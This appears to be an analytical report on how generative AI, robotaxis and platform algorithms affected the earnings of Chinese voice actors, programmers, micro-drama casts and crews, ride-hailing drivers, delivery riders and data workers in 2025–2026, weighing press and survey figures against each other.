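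Pay at the bottom of this trade was very low even before voice cloning spread. Zhao Yunfei, a former tour guide, began in 2021 at 1 yuan per 300 characters, less than a sixth of Shen's starting rate. She cut back her work in 2024 because an illness affected her voice, so cloning may not be the cause, or the only cause, of any fall in her income since then.

Some voice actors now sell AI versions of their own voices. Shen turned down a platform's offer of several tens of thousands of yuan for his, only a few months' income at his peak. His wife argued that selling would leave him no way back into the work, because the buyer could produce any number of recordings without him. The offer might look better to someone who has already lost their orders, but there are no figures on what those who accepted have earned.

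### Programmers

Programmers were the second-largest skilled group in the ILO's survey, after designers, but there is little direct evidence of what freelance coders in China charge today. The clearest case of a lost order involves a seller abroad. A Malaysian supplier asked Yajun Zhang, who founded a consultancy in Hong Kong in March 2026, for $6,000 and three weeks to build a website. She instead subscribed to a $50 AI coding tool and made the site and a logo in three days, The Wire China reports. Even if her time was worth $1,000 a day, she saved almost half the price. Chinese freelancers sell the same service, and clients like her can now do without them even if they can't code.

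Zhang has also gained from AI. She has gone independent and uses AI agents for her content, social media and media monitoring. The agents do work that might once have gone to freelancers, and that she says would otherwise take a team of five.

Most of what is known about programmers' pay in China concerns employees. The average monthly salary of computer science graduates with a bachelor's degree fell by 6.8% over three years, from 8,192 to 7,639 yuan, according to Zhaopin figures in World Journal's *年輕人瘋養「龍蝦」 背後藏失業隱憂* (2026). That drop is far smaller than any the translators describe, but the average excludes people without jobs. Fei Zhaojun, a 40-year-old programmer in Beijing, lost his job along with about 160 colleagues, two weeks after his boss asked him whether AI could soon replace human coders. He now makes short videos about ordinary people's lives but doesn't earn a living from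 them.

Several engineers in the World Journal article say one person can now do in a week what a team used to do in a month. Freelance coders would need enough orders to profit from that speed, but postings for IT and networking projects on Upwork fell by 27% in 2025.

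## What has AI done to the earnings of actors, extras and film crews?

Actors and film crews mostly work for day rates, so they lose income when a shoot is cancelled, even if those rates hold. Since February 2026 Chinese companies have cancelled many shoots, especially for micro-dramas, which are series made for mobile phones with episodes of one or two minutes. The evidence on lost work is better here than in translation or illustration, because Hengdian, a studio town in the eastern province of Zhejiang, publishes weekly figures on the crews filming there. Evidence on earnings still comes mainly from interviews.

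### Whom a live-action shoot pays

A micro-drama's episodes together last one to two hours, about as long as a film. Companies usually spend a week preparing, eight to ten days filming and up to a month on editing and other post-production, according to World Journal's *AI短劇「極速革命」 改寫影視產業生態*. A shoot needs a director, camera operators and people for lighting, sound, costumes, make-up, props and general set work. The usual crew is 60 to 90 people, against more than 200 for a traditional television series, according to *2025年中国微短剧产业格局与就业发展报告*, a Peking University report by 张, 蒋 and colleagues (2026). That report also gives actors' day rates for 2025.

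| Role | Yuan per day |
|---|---|
| Extra | 80–150 |
| Featured extra, often with a line or two | 200–600 |
| Supporting actor | 600–1,500 |
| Second male or female lead | 1,500–2,500 |
| Top lead | 20,000–30,000 |

China has no official count of micro-drama workers, so 张 and colleagues used a model to estimate that micro-dramas directly employed about 690,000 people in 2025, including 207,000 extras, for a total of 36.85 million days of work. That is an average of only about 53 days each, so many must have had other income. Some people worked far more. Zhao (2026), in *Micro-dramas reshape China's film economy*, reported for China Daily that Zhou Tao, a shopkeeper in Jiangxi province who became an extra, spent over 20 days a month on set at his busiest and could make more than 10,000 yuan.

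Actors and crew told McCarthy and Jiang that a standard day lasted 18 to 20 hours (*Quiet on set. How AI transformed China's microdrama scene*, a CNN report from Hengdian). A featured extra who gets 600 yuan for 18 hours makes about 33 yuan an hour.

### What a generated drama costs

To make a drama with AI, a director breaks the script into a storyboard, and staff generate each shot from written instructions, often trying many times before they get one they can use, then edit the shots together. Directors and editors still have work, but the producer who used to organise the set has much less to do, according to AFPBB News's *AIショートドラマ量産時代 ヒット作は宝くじ並み* (2026). A fully generated drama needs no actors, camera operators, lighting technicians or make-up artists, though it does create work for the people who write the instructions.

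The head of a Shanghai production company told World Journal that AI models cost 0.6 to 1 yuan per second of video, so generating 100 minutes once costs up to 6,000 yuan. His staff generate everything 10 to 20 times, which raises the cost to as much as 120,000 yuan before salaries and promotion.

Smaller teams make AI dramas faster and for less money. Three to five people can finish one in five to ten days, according to the Yicai (第一财经) article *12万部涌入，AI短剧杀疯了* (2026). That is 15 to 50 person-days of work. Filming a live-action drama takes 300 to 900 person-days, based on the Peking University figures, and post-production adds more.

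| Date and type | Live action (yuan) | AI (yuan) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026, high-end, 100 minutes | About 2 million | 500,000–600,000 | World Journal |
| June 2026, modern setting | 300,000–400,000 | Just over 100,000 | Zhao |
| June 2026, general | 600,000–1 million | 80,000–100,000 | AFPBB News |
| August 2026, general | From under 200,000 to over 1 million | 70,000–80,000 | 第一财经 |
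| August 2026, ordinary quality, 120 minutes | More than 150,000 | About 15,000 | McCarthy and Jiang |

These are producers' own estimates, and they don't all include the same items. In most of them, AI saves between 70% and 90%. But live action can also be very cheap. Zhoutu Culture, a production company in Zhengzhou, in central China, can film a family quarrel in a village for less than 50,000 yuan, according to Sixth Tone's *China's Short-Drama Boom Was Built on Speed. Then AI Got Faster*. It keeps costs down by keeping shoots short, so cast and crew are paid for fewer days.

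### Where the 75% comes from

The number of live-action micro-dramas fell by about 75% in the first quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, the Associated Press reported in the Los Angeles Times, crediting only "Chinese media reports". 闪电新闻's *一季度AI短剧占比超95%* (2026), a short news item from June, and IT之家's *AI 短剧爆火* (2026), from October, instead give 75% as the fall in the number of shoots started. Neither identifies who counted the shoots or clearly ties the figure to the first quarter.

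The 75% fall can't be a fall in releases. The China Netcasting Services Association, an industry body, counted about 128,000 new micro-dramas in the first quarter, of which 122,000 were made with AI. That leaves about 6,000 live-action dramas. For that to be a 75% fall, 24,000 would have had to come out in the first quarter of 2025, but the total for that whole year was only 33,000.

Even as a count of shoots, a 75% fall looks high for the full quarter, because several actors remember January as busy. If January accounted for a third of the first quarter's shoots the year before and stayed level, the quarter's total would have fallen by only 67% even with no filming in February and March. The figure better fits the weeks after the mid-February Spring Festival.

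Hengdian's figures do show a fall of that size, though later in the year. The number of vertical-drama crews starting work there in the third quarter was 82.5% lower than a year before, according to 温州网's *竖屏剧组暴跌82.5%，15万群演“投喂”AI？* (2026), a Jiefang Daily report based on the studio's weekly bulletins. In the busiest week of August, 24 crews were filming, down from 106 in August 2025. A Sina Finance report, *杨紫吐槽“横店坏马多”，背后真相更扎心* (2026), counts 150 crews in August 2025 and 33 in May 2026. Its August 2025 count is higher, but both series fell by nearly four fifths.

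The 82.5% fall is measured against an exceptional year. Crews began 4,016 vertical dramas in Hengdian in 2025, 237% more than in 2024, according to *AI微短剧占比达95%！从横店遇冷看产业变局* (2026), a report from China National Radio (央广网). That is an average of about 1,000 new crews a quarter in 2025, compared with about 300 in 2024. If the third quarter of 2025 was average, an 82.5% fall leaves about 175. Hengdian has therefore lost all the growth of the boom year and probably some of the work it had before.

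### Fewer days and lower rates

Luo Haoyu, an actor in Zhengzhou, worked up to 28 days a month during the boom and made around 20,000 yuan. In the three months after the Spring Festival he worked 20 days in total, and his income fell to roughly 5,000 yuan a month, Sixth Tone reports. In Hengdian, an actor who goes by Junlin filmed 25 days a month in the spring but only seven in June. Wu Weibin, who specialises in playing the fathers of rich bosses, earned 1,500 yuan a day and worked 28 or 29 days a month at his peak. After the Spring Festival he had no work for more than half a month, according to World Journal's *曾每月拍片29天 「霸總爹」被AI演員甩下車*. By some time in April he had finished one drama.

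Rates have fallen too, especially for mid-level actors. Cheng Qiao, who played leading and supporting roles in Hengdian, used to earn 800 to 1,500 yuan a day, according to Caixin's *How AI Took Over China's Micro-Drama Industry in 90 Days* (2026). By the summer of 2026, companies were offering as little as 300 yuan a day for leading roles that once paid thousands, actors told McCarthy and Jiang. The actress Chen Yuxi's rate had risen from 800 to 3,000 yuan a day by the end of 2025, but she then cut it by a third and still had to pay for her own travel on some jobs. Overtime pay is also disappearing, and she once filmed for 27 hours for a single day's fee, according to 鉅亨網's *AI短劇爆發！橫店演員剛走紅就無戲可拍*.

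If Junlin had also cut her rate by a third, her income would have fallen by 81%, compared with 72% from the lost days alone. The 81% figure is close to the broadest figures available, from the state broadcaster CCTV. By July, pay had fallen by more than 50% for leading actors and by more than 80% on average for mid-tier ones, according to Chen (2026), *Out-of-work Chinese actors turn to theme parks as immersive characters*. It isn't clear whether CCTV measured day rates or monthly earnings, which matters a lot for people who also work fewer days.

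Extras have lost income mainly because they get fewer days of work. Sina Finance found them earning 90 yuan a day in Hengdian, which is within the 80 to 150 yuan they earned in 2025, although reports have presented pay below 100 yuan as a drop. Many now wait ten days for a job, and at 90 yuan a job that comes to about 270 yuan a month. Featured extras also get fewer days, and their daily rate in Hengdian has fallen from as much as 600 yuan to 300.

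Crews can lose paid days even when a shoot goes ahead. In July, Li Jun, a director at Zhoutu, had three days and about 200,000 yuan for a drama that would have taken seven or eight days and 300,000 yuan a year earlier. Her core crew of about 30 was nearly unchanged, but about ten stunt and effects jobs had gone. A crew member paid the same day rate as before would earn about 60% less from the production. Fan Xiang, a cameraman, had only one job in March and made less than 5,000 yuan, according to The Standard's *Short AI films shake up micro drama industry*. He had waited more than six months for pay from an earlier drama.

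Many have turned to other work. Set builders take renovation jobs, and make-up artists and photographers sell portrait sessions to tourists. Xu Peng, who made nearly ten micro-dramas between July 2025 and January 2026, now sells vegetables at markets in his home town, according to the Shanghai magazine 新民周刊 (2026). Some actors sell goods on livestreams, where they compete with computer-generated presenters and where most human streamers already earned very little before 2026. Others sell companies the permanent right to use their likeness. 央广网 reports prices of between 100 and 1,500 yuan for this, and Wu used to make 1,500 yuan in one day.

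### The film slump and the end of guaranteed money

Film and television work was already shrinking when micro-dramas took off. Directors and camera crews moved into micro-dramas because companies were making fewer long series, 张 and colleagues found. Box-office takings have fallen by more than 10 billion yuan in 2026, and investors are wary of any film project above 30 million yuan, according to 闪电新闻. Advertising, which also employs camera crews, has smaller budgets too. In Global Times' *China reiterates support for live-action micro-dramas, vows to regulate AI productions*, Yin Jiaxuan, an actor who now takes more jobs at tourist attractions, blames falling investment and changes in platform policy as well as AI.

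The slump helps explain why so many people were competing for each role, but not why the roles vanished within weeks in February 2026, because micro-drama itself was booming. Its revenue roughly doubled in 2025, to about 100 billion yuan.

That February, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, released Seedance 2.0, a model that generates realistic video for about 1 yuan per second. Soon afterwards, its micro-drama platform, Hongguo, began withdrawing guaranteed funding from many small and medium-sized live-action projects. Some platforms had been paying 300,000 to 500,000 yuan or more for each approved project, often enough to cover the whole cost of filming, a producer told Zhao. Many of the companies that won these projects and passed them on to cheaper crews closed early in 2026. Some of the work in 2025 therefore depended on a subsidy that could have ended even without AI, though platforms have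 less reason to pay for live action once they can fill their catalogues with AI-generated dramas.

Companies made AI dramas in place of live-action ones, which suggests that AI was the main cause. A shortage of money or viewers alone would have led them to make fewer dramas of every kind. Zhuoyuan, which made more than 500 live-action dramas in 2025, filmed fewer than ten between the Spring Festival and July but produced 30 to 40 AI dramas a month, according to World Journal's *觀眾看膩AI片 真人短劇靠靈魂贏流量*. Its AI dramas drew about as many views and as much revenue as live-action ones of similar scale. The company that had wanted Xu back after the holiday cut more than half its live-action projects and used AI to produce several of those scripts instead.

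### Too many AI dramas, and the push to film people again

China's broadcasting regulator counted 430,000 new micro-dramas in the first eight months of 2026, 13 times the total for all of 2025, and more than 90% of them were made with AI. Few are likely to have made money. AFPBB News reports that a design company in Shenzhen spent about 200,000 yuan on 11 AI dramas and a month later had earned a few hundred yuan. Industry insiders quoted in *AI Short Drama Boom Could End in Losses for 99% of Newcomers* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2026) expect nearly all inexperienced entrants to lose money.

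Losses like these don't necessarily lead investors back to live action. A producer in Hengdian told Jiefang Daily that a live-action drama now costs at least 200,000 yuan, while the cheapest AI dramas cost less than 10,000. For the price of one live-action drama, an investor hoping for a hit could therefore make 20 AI dramas. Live action would be the better bet only if each drama were much more likely to become a hit than an AI one.

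Viewers complained about identical faces and formulaic plots. AI dramas made up over 95% of new releases in the first quarter but drew only 4% of views, according to industry association figures in World Journal, though many had been out for only a few weeks. But on 7 October, 19 of the 20 most popular dramas on Hongguo were AI-made, IT之家 reports. Oksana, a 26-year-old actress who has lost nearly all her roles to AI dramas, watches them too and describes herself as "obsessed" in *AI micro dramas turn China's entertainment industry on its head* (2026), a story from the Australian broadcaster ABC.

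Some companies went back to filming because of problems with AI. At one, nearly 70% of the AI dramas made in March and April failed official review, 新民周刊 reports, some for violence and others because a generated character had come to look like a celebrity. Several firms found that regenerating footage repeatedly used up the money AI had saved. They now film 90% of each new drama with real actors, but they start only two or three a month.

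Platforms and officials have also backed live action. By May, ByteDance had pledged 1.5 billion yuan for it, and six large platforms had announced at least 6 billion yuan of planned investment. In July, Hengdian stopped charging rent for more than 130 studios. In November, the regulator repeated its support for live-action dramas and said that human actors' emotional expression remains essential.

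It is doubtful that this has brought back much work. The industry association's figures show AI's share of releases falling to 64% in the second quarter, but the association was probably counting a narrower group of dramas than the government was. Government figures put new AI dramas at about 1,600 a day in the first half of the year, which means roughly 168,000 in the second quarter. If those were 64% of releases, about 94,000 dramas would have been made without AI in three months, nearly three times the output of all 2025. In Hengdian, where an actress had spoken of a recovery from June, only 18 vertical-drama crews were filming in the last week of October.

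Zhoutu's founder, Wang Huan, has cut his full-time staff from more than 500 to around 200. He is reluctant to rely on platform money again, and raised the possibility with Sixth Tone that Hongguo could suddenly stop providing it.

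## Are robotaxis, delivery robots and platform algorithms cutting drivers' and riders' earnings?

Ride-hailing drivers' pay fell by 1.8% in 2025, while food-delivery riders' pay rose by about 10%. Robotaxis can take drivers' trips only in cities where they have permits, whereas video models emptied film sets all over China within weeks. Robotaxis probably account for well under 1% of the country's ride-hailing trips, so in most places they can't be the reason drivers earn less. Falling fares and the large number of drivers matter more. The software that assigns orders may also matter, but the evidence comes mostly from drivers, who can't see how it works.

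### What an hour of driving pays

Bao Zhang, the former software tester in Beijing, keeps about 6,000 yuan a month after car costs and works roughly 17 hours a day. The Reuters story in Business Standard doesn't give his days per month, but if he works 26 days, or 442 hours, he earns about 13.6 yuan an hour. Two hours of breaks a day would raise this to 15.4 yuan, and working all 30 days would lower it to 11.8. All three figures are far below Beijing's 2019 minimum hourly wage of 24 yuan.

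He is one driver, but full-time drivers in Haikou, on the southern island of Hainan, did not do much better. The city's transport authority found that they were online about 13 hours a day and took in 200 to 280 yuan after the platform's commission, according to *新就业形态健康发展视域下平台劳动控制的政治经济学分析* (Liu, Zhang and Zhou, 2026), a study of how ride-hailing apps control drivers' work.

| Whose pay | When | Yuan per hour | Costs |
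|---|---|---|---|
| Bao Zhang, Beijing | 2026 | About 13.6 | Already deducted |
| Full-time drivers, Haikou | Early 2025 | 15–22 | Car costs still to come off |
| Food-delivery riders, national average | 2025 | 37.3 | Not specified |

Job advertisements are more encouraging. Tang reports that more than 80% of the driving, delivery and similar platform jobs advertised in 2025 offered between 8,001 and 15,000 yuan a month, though the share offering more than 15,000 yuan fell to 2.4%. The advertised pay may well be what a driver takes in before paying for the car.

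### How many trips robotaxis take

Apollo Go, run by the internet company Baidu, is China's largest robotaxi service. In its third-quarter results, Baidu (2026) called Shenzhen one of its largest markets and reported that driverless rides there had grown by about 170% in three months. It gave neither total rides nor fleet size for the city. Its rival Pony AI runs driverless cars across more than 1,000 square kilometres of Guangzhou, serves Shenzhen's airport, and has begun to deploy cars in Hangzhou and Chongqing, according to its *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). The technology site 钛媒体 reports in *小马智行三季报* (2026) that Pony AI had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September, including some abroad, up from 1,975 three months earlier.

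Robotaxis complete far fewer rides than human drivers. Passengers in China ordered 963 million ride-hailing trips in December 2025, or about 31 million a day. Apollo Go completed 3.2 million rides in the first quarter of 2026, or about 36,000 a day, according to *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (王, 2026), a self-published article on a business newspaper's platform. A comparison with the American operator Waymo in City News Service's *China's Robotaxi 'Profit Milestone' Depends on How You Calculate It* implies that Apollo Go completed about 350,000 rides a week, or 50,000 a day, which must describe a busy week rather than the quarter's average.

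The best available figure for Pony comes from Shenzhen, where its newest cars averaged 23 orders a day in February, according to 虎嗅's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026). The table generously applies that rate to every Pony car. Its last row applies the same rate to the million robotaxis that the bank Morgan Stanley estimates China could have by 2035, as reported in *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026).

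| Robotaxis | Trips a day | Compared with 31 million ride-hailing trips |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Go, first quarter of 2026 | About 36,000 | 0.1% |
| Pony's 2,768 cars at 23 trips each | About 64,000 | 0.2% |
| One million cars at 23 trips each | 23 million | 74% |

Apollo Go and Pony together therefore carry about 0.3% as many trips as human drivers do. Smaller operators add to that, but they appear far too small to bring the total to 1%. Even if all of Apollo Go's and Pony's passengers would otherwise have called a human driver, the driver in the earlier invented example, who takes in 10,140 yuan a month and keeps 6,140, would lose only about 30 yuan a month.

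Lower fares are the bigger threat to the driver in the example. Pony's cars in Shenzhen each brought in 338 yuan a day, or just under 15 yuan a trip. The company reported an operating profit per car at that price, after the direct costs of running the car but not the cost of developing it. If competition forced the driver down to the same price, his 338 monthly trips would bring in about 4,970 yuan. After paying 4,000 yuan for the car, he would keep less than 1,000.

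Pony's advantage comes partly from paying no driver. Its insurance also costs only about 40% of the premium for a taxi with a driver. But the cars need enough passengers close together to stay busy. 虎嗅 points out that once a company has covered a city's busiest districts, an extra robotaxi may mostly take trips from the company's other robotaxis.

### Wuhan, with and without robotaxis

If robotaxis have cut drivers' earnings anywhere, it is most likely in Wuhan, where Baidu launched its driverless commercial service in August 2022. Before April 2026 Baidu had more than 1,000 cars there, according to Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, or more than 500, according to GZH's *Táxis-robôs param na China por aparente 'falha técnica', diz polícia* (2026). Trips peaked at 20 per car per day, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026).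 The fleet may therefore have made 10,000 to 20,000 trips on its busiest days, roughly as many as 800 to 1,500 human drivers making 13 trips each.

Human drivers couldn't match robotaxi fares. 王 reports that a 10-kilometre ride cost 4 to 16 yuan by robotaxi and 18 to 30 yuan by ordinary taxi. Liu and colleagues cite a robotaxi passenger who paid about 12 yuan for 7 kilometres, nearly 50% less than the price of an ordinary ride-hailing car.

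Liu and colleagues interviewed 248 ride-hailing and taxi drivers in October and November 2025, including 100 in Wuhan. The Wuhan drivers generally complained of too many cars and too few orders, and the researchers concluded that cheap robotaxis were drawing passengers away. They didn't measure the effect on drivers' earnings. Wuhan also had a surplus of human drivers, which may have contributed to the shortage of orders.

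The French motoring site Caradisiac gives a much higher figure in *Robotaxis*, writing that taxi drivers' incomes fell by nearly 50% in some districts of Wuhan, but it names no source. For the driver in the earlier example, a drop that large would mean losing about 30% of his fares, which could happen in a small area full of robotaxis. But Caradisiac also reports a minimum fare of 1.5 yuan per kilometre, or at least 15 yuan for a 10-kilometre ride, which is hard to reconcile with the prices 王 gives. The 50% figure shouldn't be relied on without better evidence.

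On 31 March 2026 at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go cars stopped in the middle of Wuhan's roads, some with passengers inside. Police blamed a system failure. The next day Baidu stopped taking orders across the city, according to the news site 凤凰网科技 in *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Regulators also froze new robotaxi permits until they completed an industry-wide safety review in late June, according to Bloomberg's sources in *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (The Straits Times, 2026).

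Service has returned slowly. In early August residents could again book cars in three outlying districts, although users in one of them, Caidian, waited a long time and got no car. In November city officials said Apollo Go was running road tests in one development zone to prepare for a phased return to commercial service.

The shutdown was a rare opportunity to measure how robotaxis affect drivers' pay, because it took the robotaxis off the roads of a large city overnight for a reason unrelated to demand for rides. If robotaxis had been taking a large share of trips, human drivers' orders in Wuhan should have risen noticeably from March to April, relative to orders in a similar city without robotaxis. The platforms have the order data to check this. Press coverage dealt mainly with safety, permits and Baidu's business. 王 quotes a driver who found that traffic flowed better without the robotaxis,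 but gives no driver's income before or after the shutdown.

### Delivery robots and drones

The claim that automated delivery cuts workers' earnings is so far mostly a forecast. In *中国：消費低迷の深層・非正規雇用の急増* (2026), Saito, a researcher at the Daiwa Institute of Research in Tokyo, expects self-driving vehicles to displace food-delivery and courier jobs if they come into wide use. Pony has begun to place driverless light trucks with logistics companies in China's largest cities. These trucks compete more directly with van drivers than with riders who deliver hot meals to people's doors.

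The number of food-delivery riders grew by 6% in 2025, to 15.9 million, and their average pay also rose. Robots and drones can't have replaced much of the work nationally by then, though they may have taken orders on particular routes or campuses.

### How an app decides who gets a trip

Software that assigns ride-hailing orders was putting pressure on drivers' pay years before generative AI tools such as ChatGPT. Based on their interviews, Liu and colleagues report that the app gives each driver's account a weight, calculated from dozens of constantly changing measures. These include how fast drivers accept orders, how often they refuse them, whether they work at rush hour and how passengers rate them. Drivers with a higher weight are offered the better trips first. The platform takes its commission from the fare, and the driver's conduct on that trip affects the weight used to assign the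 next one.

Drivers call keeping the weight up *yanghao*, or "nurturing the account". One driver told researchers that a complaint can take away 12 points, which take 500 orders to earn back, or more than five weeks at 13 orders a day. Drivers can't transfer the weight to another platform, so those who switch have to start again.

A ranking on its own only moves orders from one driver to another. It lowers average hourly earnings if it makes drivers accept worse trips or wait longer, and Liu and colleagues argue that it does both. Drivers told the researchers that they take discounted rides, and trips likely to end in a long empty drive back, because they fear they will lose better orders later if they refuse. They also stay online at rush hour and at weekends to protect their weight in the ranking. Most of those interviewed worked 10 to 14 hours a day.

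In a hypothetical example, a driver makes ten trips in a day and would normally keep 30 yuan from each, but he accepts three discounted trips that leave him 18 yuan each. He takes in 264 yuan instead of 300, 12% less. If the car costs him 154 yuan a day, his take-home pay drops from 146 to 110 yuan, about 25%, for the same hours. He may still be right to accept the three trips if refusing them would leave him with fewer orders for the next month.

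The study is less convincing when it claims that the algorithm holds hourly pay within a narrow range. The researchers report that most drivers earned about the same per hour however hard they worked, but they don't publish the range. Steady hourly pay also means that a driver who works 10% longer earns 10% more. A surplus of drivers could keep hourly pay low without any help from the software. To separate the two, researchers would need the platforms' own records of which trips the app offered to whom. Drivers can't see the formula, and the researchers had to rely on their accounts and an interview with the head of the union at the ride-hailing company Didi's Wuhan operation. (Proposed rules on gig workers' pay and rest, which CNA's *No easy gig* (2026) describes, belong to the later discussion of protection.)

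Several large platforms reduced their commissions in 2025, which can be worth hundreds of yuan a month to a driver, according to Zhang (2026), in *The new cohort of tech-savvy, blue-collar workers*, an article in the state-run magazine Beijing Review. That amount is plausible. If the commission drops from 30% to 27%, the driver's share of each fare rises from 70% to 73%. The driver who took in 10,140 yuan a month would get about 435 yuan more, raising his take-home pay by 7%. Average pay in ride-hailing still fell in 2025, so something else must have reduced drivers' pay by more than the lower commissions raised it.

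### How many drivers share the trips

China had 7.48 million licensed ride-hailing drivers in 2024. The China New Employment Forms Research Center counted 37.23 million drivers in 2025, according to 聯合早報's *內地靈活就業人數今年料高達3.2億 學者憂間歇性失業或更普遍*. If all 37.23 million had worked on the same day, they would have averaged less than one trip each, so the count presumably includes people who drive occasionally or who signed up and stopped.

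At Shenzhen's rate of 13 trips per car a day, about 2.4 million cars could handle all 31 million daily trips, so there are about three licensed drivers for each full day of work. Some drive part-time and some share a car, but many log on and wait. Didi alone recruited more than 770,000 new drivers in April and May 2025.

At least four cities, including Shenzhen, warned newcomers between April and July 2026 that the market was full, according to Reuters. *中國「靈活就業」飆至3.2億人 大學畢業就業難* (盧, 2026) reports that drivers in cities that issued warnings were getting fewer than ten orders a day and working more than 11 hours. A government adviser told Reuters that the warnings were only meant to raise awareness, because preventing people from taking up such work would become "a social stability issue".

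Drivers earned little in cities where robotaxis weren't the problem, which is the best evidence that too many drivers and low fares can depress incomes on their own. In Zibo, in the eastern province of Shandong, 72 ride-hailing companies held permits in March 2025 and a car averaged about ten orders a day. Liu and colleagues report that, after costs, drivers there and in the smaller city of Wuhu often make little more per hour than the local minimum wage. They describe competition from robotaxis only in Wuhan.

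But a growing number of drivers can't explain the whole fall in pay, because the number of ride-hailing drivers fell by 2–3% in 2025, by the research centre's count. If demand and fares had held steady, the remaining drivers should have had more trips and earned more. Either more of them were on the road at once than the count suggests, or each trip paid less. Liu and colleagues describe a price war in which platforms offer coupons and cut-price rides and pass part of the cost on to drivers. This now affects taxi drivers too, because fewer people hail cabs in the street and many cabs get 50–80% of their trips through the apps.

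### Why riders' pay rose, and whether it lasted

Food-delivery riders are the main counterexample to the claim that gig workers' incomes have fallen. The research centre put their average income at 8,325 yuan a month in 2025. News reports describe its growth differently.

Semafor wrote that riders' annual income growth exceeded 10% from 2023 to 2025. 鍾, in *「靈活就業」破3億人 中國藍領收入增速連六年超過白領*, gives "three-year compound growth" above 10% and lists hourly pay of 37.3 yuan separately. Reuters instead reported that hourly pay rose 11% in 2025 alone. The most natural reading is that income per rider grew by a little over 10% a year, in which case the average rider made no more than about 6,880 yuan a month in 2023. If 10% was the total growth over the period, the 2023 figure could have been as high as 7,570 yuan.

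Hourly pay seems to have risen too. Saito, who read the centre's report, attributes riders' high incomes to better hourly pay combined with long hours. At 37.3 yuan an hour, earning 8,325 yuan a month takes 223 hours, or 26 days of more than eight and a half hours. If monthly and hourly pay both grew by about a tenth in 2025, riders earned more without working much longer.

Riders' pay grew much faster than that of other manual workers, whose average pay rose by about 1.5% a year between 2023 and 2025. It rose even as the number of riders grew. With 6% more riders each earning roughly 10% more in 2025, the total paid to riders would have grown by about 17%. Saito explains that delivery took business from restaurants' own premises, and that platforms offer bonuses for completing more orders when they need riders. Software also scores riders and allocates their orders, so such algorithms don't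 lower pay in every market. When orders grow faster than the workforce, platforms have to pay more to get meals delivered.

The average includes many poorly paid riders. Experienced riders can make more than 12,000 yuan a month, partly because platforms give better orders to people with high ratings. Riders also leave so quickly that a survey may miss many who earned too little to stay. *外卖骑手的就业脆弱性研究* (2026), a study in the journal 中国经济问题 based on a national survey, found that 83.7% of riders fell short on several measures of job quality, with low income and overwork among the main reasons.

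It is uncertain whether the rise continued into 2026. 盧 wrote in June that riders were finding it harder to get orders and earning less for each one, but gave no amounts or source. Saito doubts that such gains can last. Li, the cleaner who delivers food in the evenings, suspects that the growing number of riders is already lowering pay per order, though he told Reuters he has "no choice" but to carry on.

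## Does AI also create gig work, and what does it pay?

AI also creates gig work in China, mostly for people who produce training data for models and robots. Acting out household movements for a robot company pays about 180 yuan a day. A professional who writes problems for a chatbot earns 100 to 500 yuan for several hours' work, if the platform accepts it. Most of this work comes irregularly, and the known numbers of workers are small compared with those in the trades that AI has hurt.

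### Labelling pictures, text and sound

Data annotators draw boxes around cars and pedestrians in photographs, cut recordings into words, or score a chatbot's answers. At the end of 2025 China had seven annotation bases with 95,000 workers, according to government figures in Global Times' *China's data annotation industry highlights how employment evolves with tech advancement*.

Many annotators work in computer rooms in inland provinces such as Guizhou and Shanxi. Sixth Tone's *Behind China's AI Boom Are Computer Rooms Full of Rural Workers*, an essay by a researcher who has studied these centres for five years, describes one in a community of resettled mountain villagers. A large technology company supplied the orders, and the community provided three years of free space. In return, the centre gave priority to middle-aged women, mothers and people with little schooling. The work requires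 patience but no qualifications. Orders fluctuate, and workers leave when they run out.

Other annotators work online and are paid only for what the platform accepts. Novaknown's *China's Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026) cites a person who did basic labelling for ByteDance's Xpert platform and made 800 to 1,200 yuan a month after rejections. The pay was about 80 yuan an hour, more than twice the average for food-delivery riders, but the monthly total implies only 10 to 15 hours of work. Tasks often disappeared before people could open them.

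In *An AI job boom* (Yang, 2026), ten data workers in China and Australia described their pay. Most did general labelling for as little as A$6 a day, roughly 30 yuan. The sample is tiny, and Yang doesn't give separate figures for the two countries.

### Professionals who train models

In September 2026 the news site Rest of World reported that Chinese professionals were training AI models for about $15 to $74. This is the rate per task, and each task takes several hours, according to *Lao động Trung Quốc huấn luyện AI cách thay thế mình*, Báo Mới's Vietnamese summary of the report. Alibaba's platform, Siriser, recruits teachers, engineers and composers. ByteDance says its Xpert platform has signed up more than 50,000 experts, including writers and therapists. Independent platforms such as TalentsAI and MeetChances also hire part-timers.

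Trainers take a problem from their own work, upload the material and write out how they would solve it, without using AI. Liu, who has a master's degree in law, plays a client asking for advice or tells the model to write a judgment, then marks the answer. Cuicui, an architect in her forties who has designed stadiums and hospitals, logs in to TalentsAI after her day job and teaches a model to write building proposals. Her income has halved in five years, which Novaknown attributes to weaker government spending on infrastructure.

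If a task takes three hours, a rate of 100 to 500 yuan per task works out to 33 to 167 yuan an hour. If the platform rejects one task in four, the range drops to 25 to 125 yuan. Trainers also have to think of problems that the model can't yet solve. This takes longer as models improve, so their hourly pay can fall even if the rate per task stays the same.

Siriser's terms of June 2026 treat trainers as commercial collaborators, so Alibaba takes on no duty to pay social insurance for them. The company can refuse to pay for work it rejects, and can sell what trainers submit without paying them again. Xpert's terms also let the operator decide whether a task earns anything. Neither set of terms shows how often work goes unpaid. Jessica, a software engineer in Shanghai with 20 years' experience, thinks a few hundred yuan is poor pay for the effort, but she does the work because she doesn't know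 how long she will keep her job.

A December 2025 report, which Novaknown also cites, put pay for specialist tasks in finance, law and medicine at 300 to 1,000 yuan. Rates may have fallen since then, but the two ranges can't be compared directly because the one in the Rest of World report covers more professions and platforms.

### Teaching robots to move

Robot makers need recordings of people doing ordinary things. The head of a large training centre in Beijing says in The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human-collected training data* that training a robot in one basic skill takes thousands of sets of data. China shipped 23,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, but he says fewer than 5% can do practical work on a production line.

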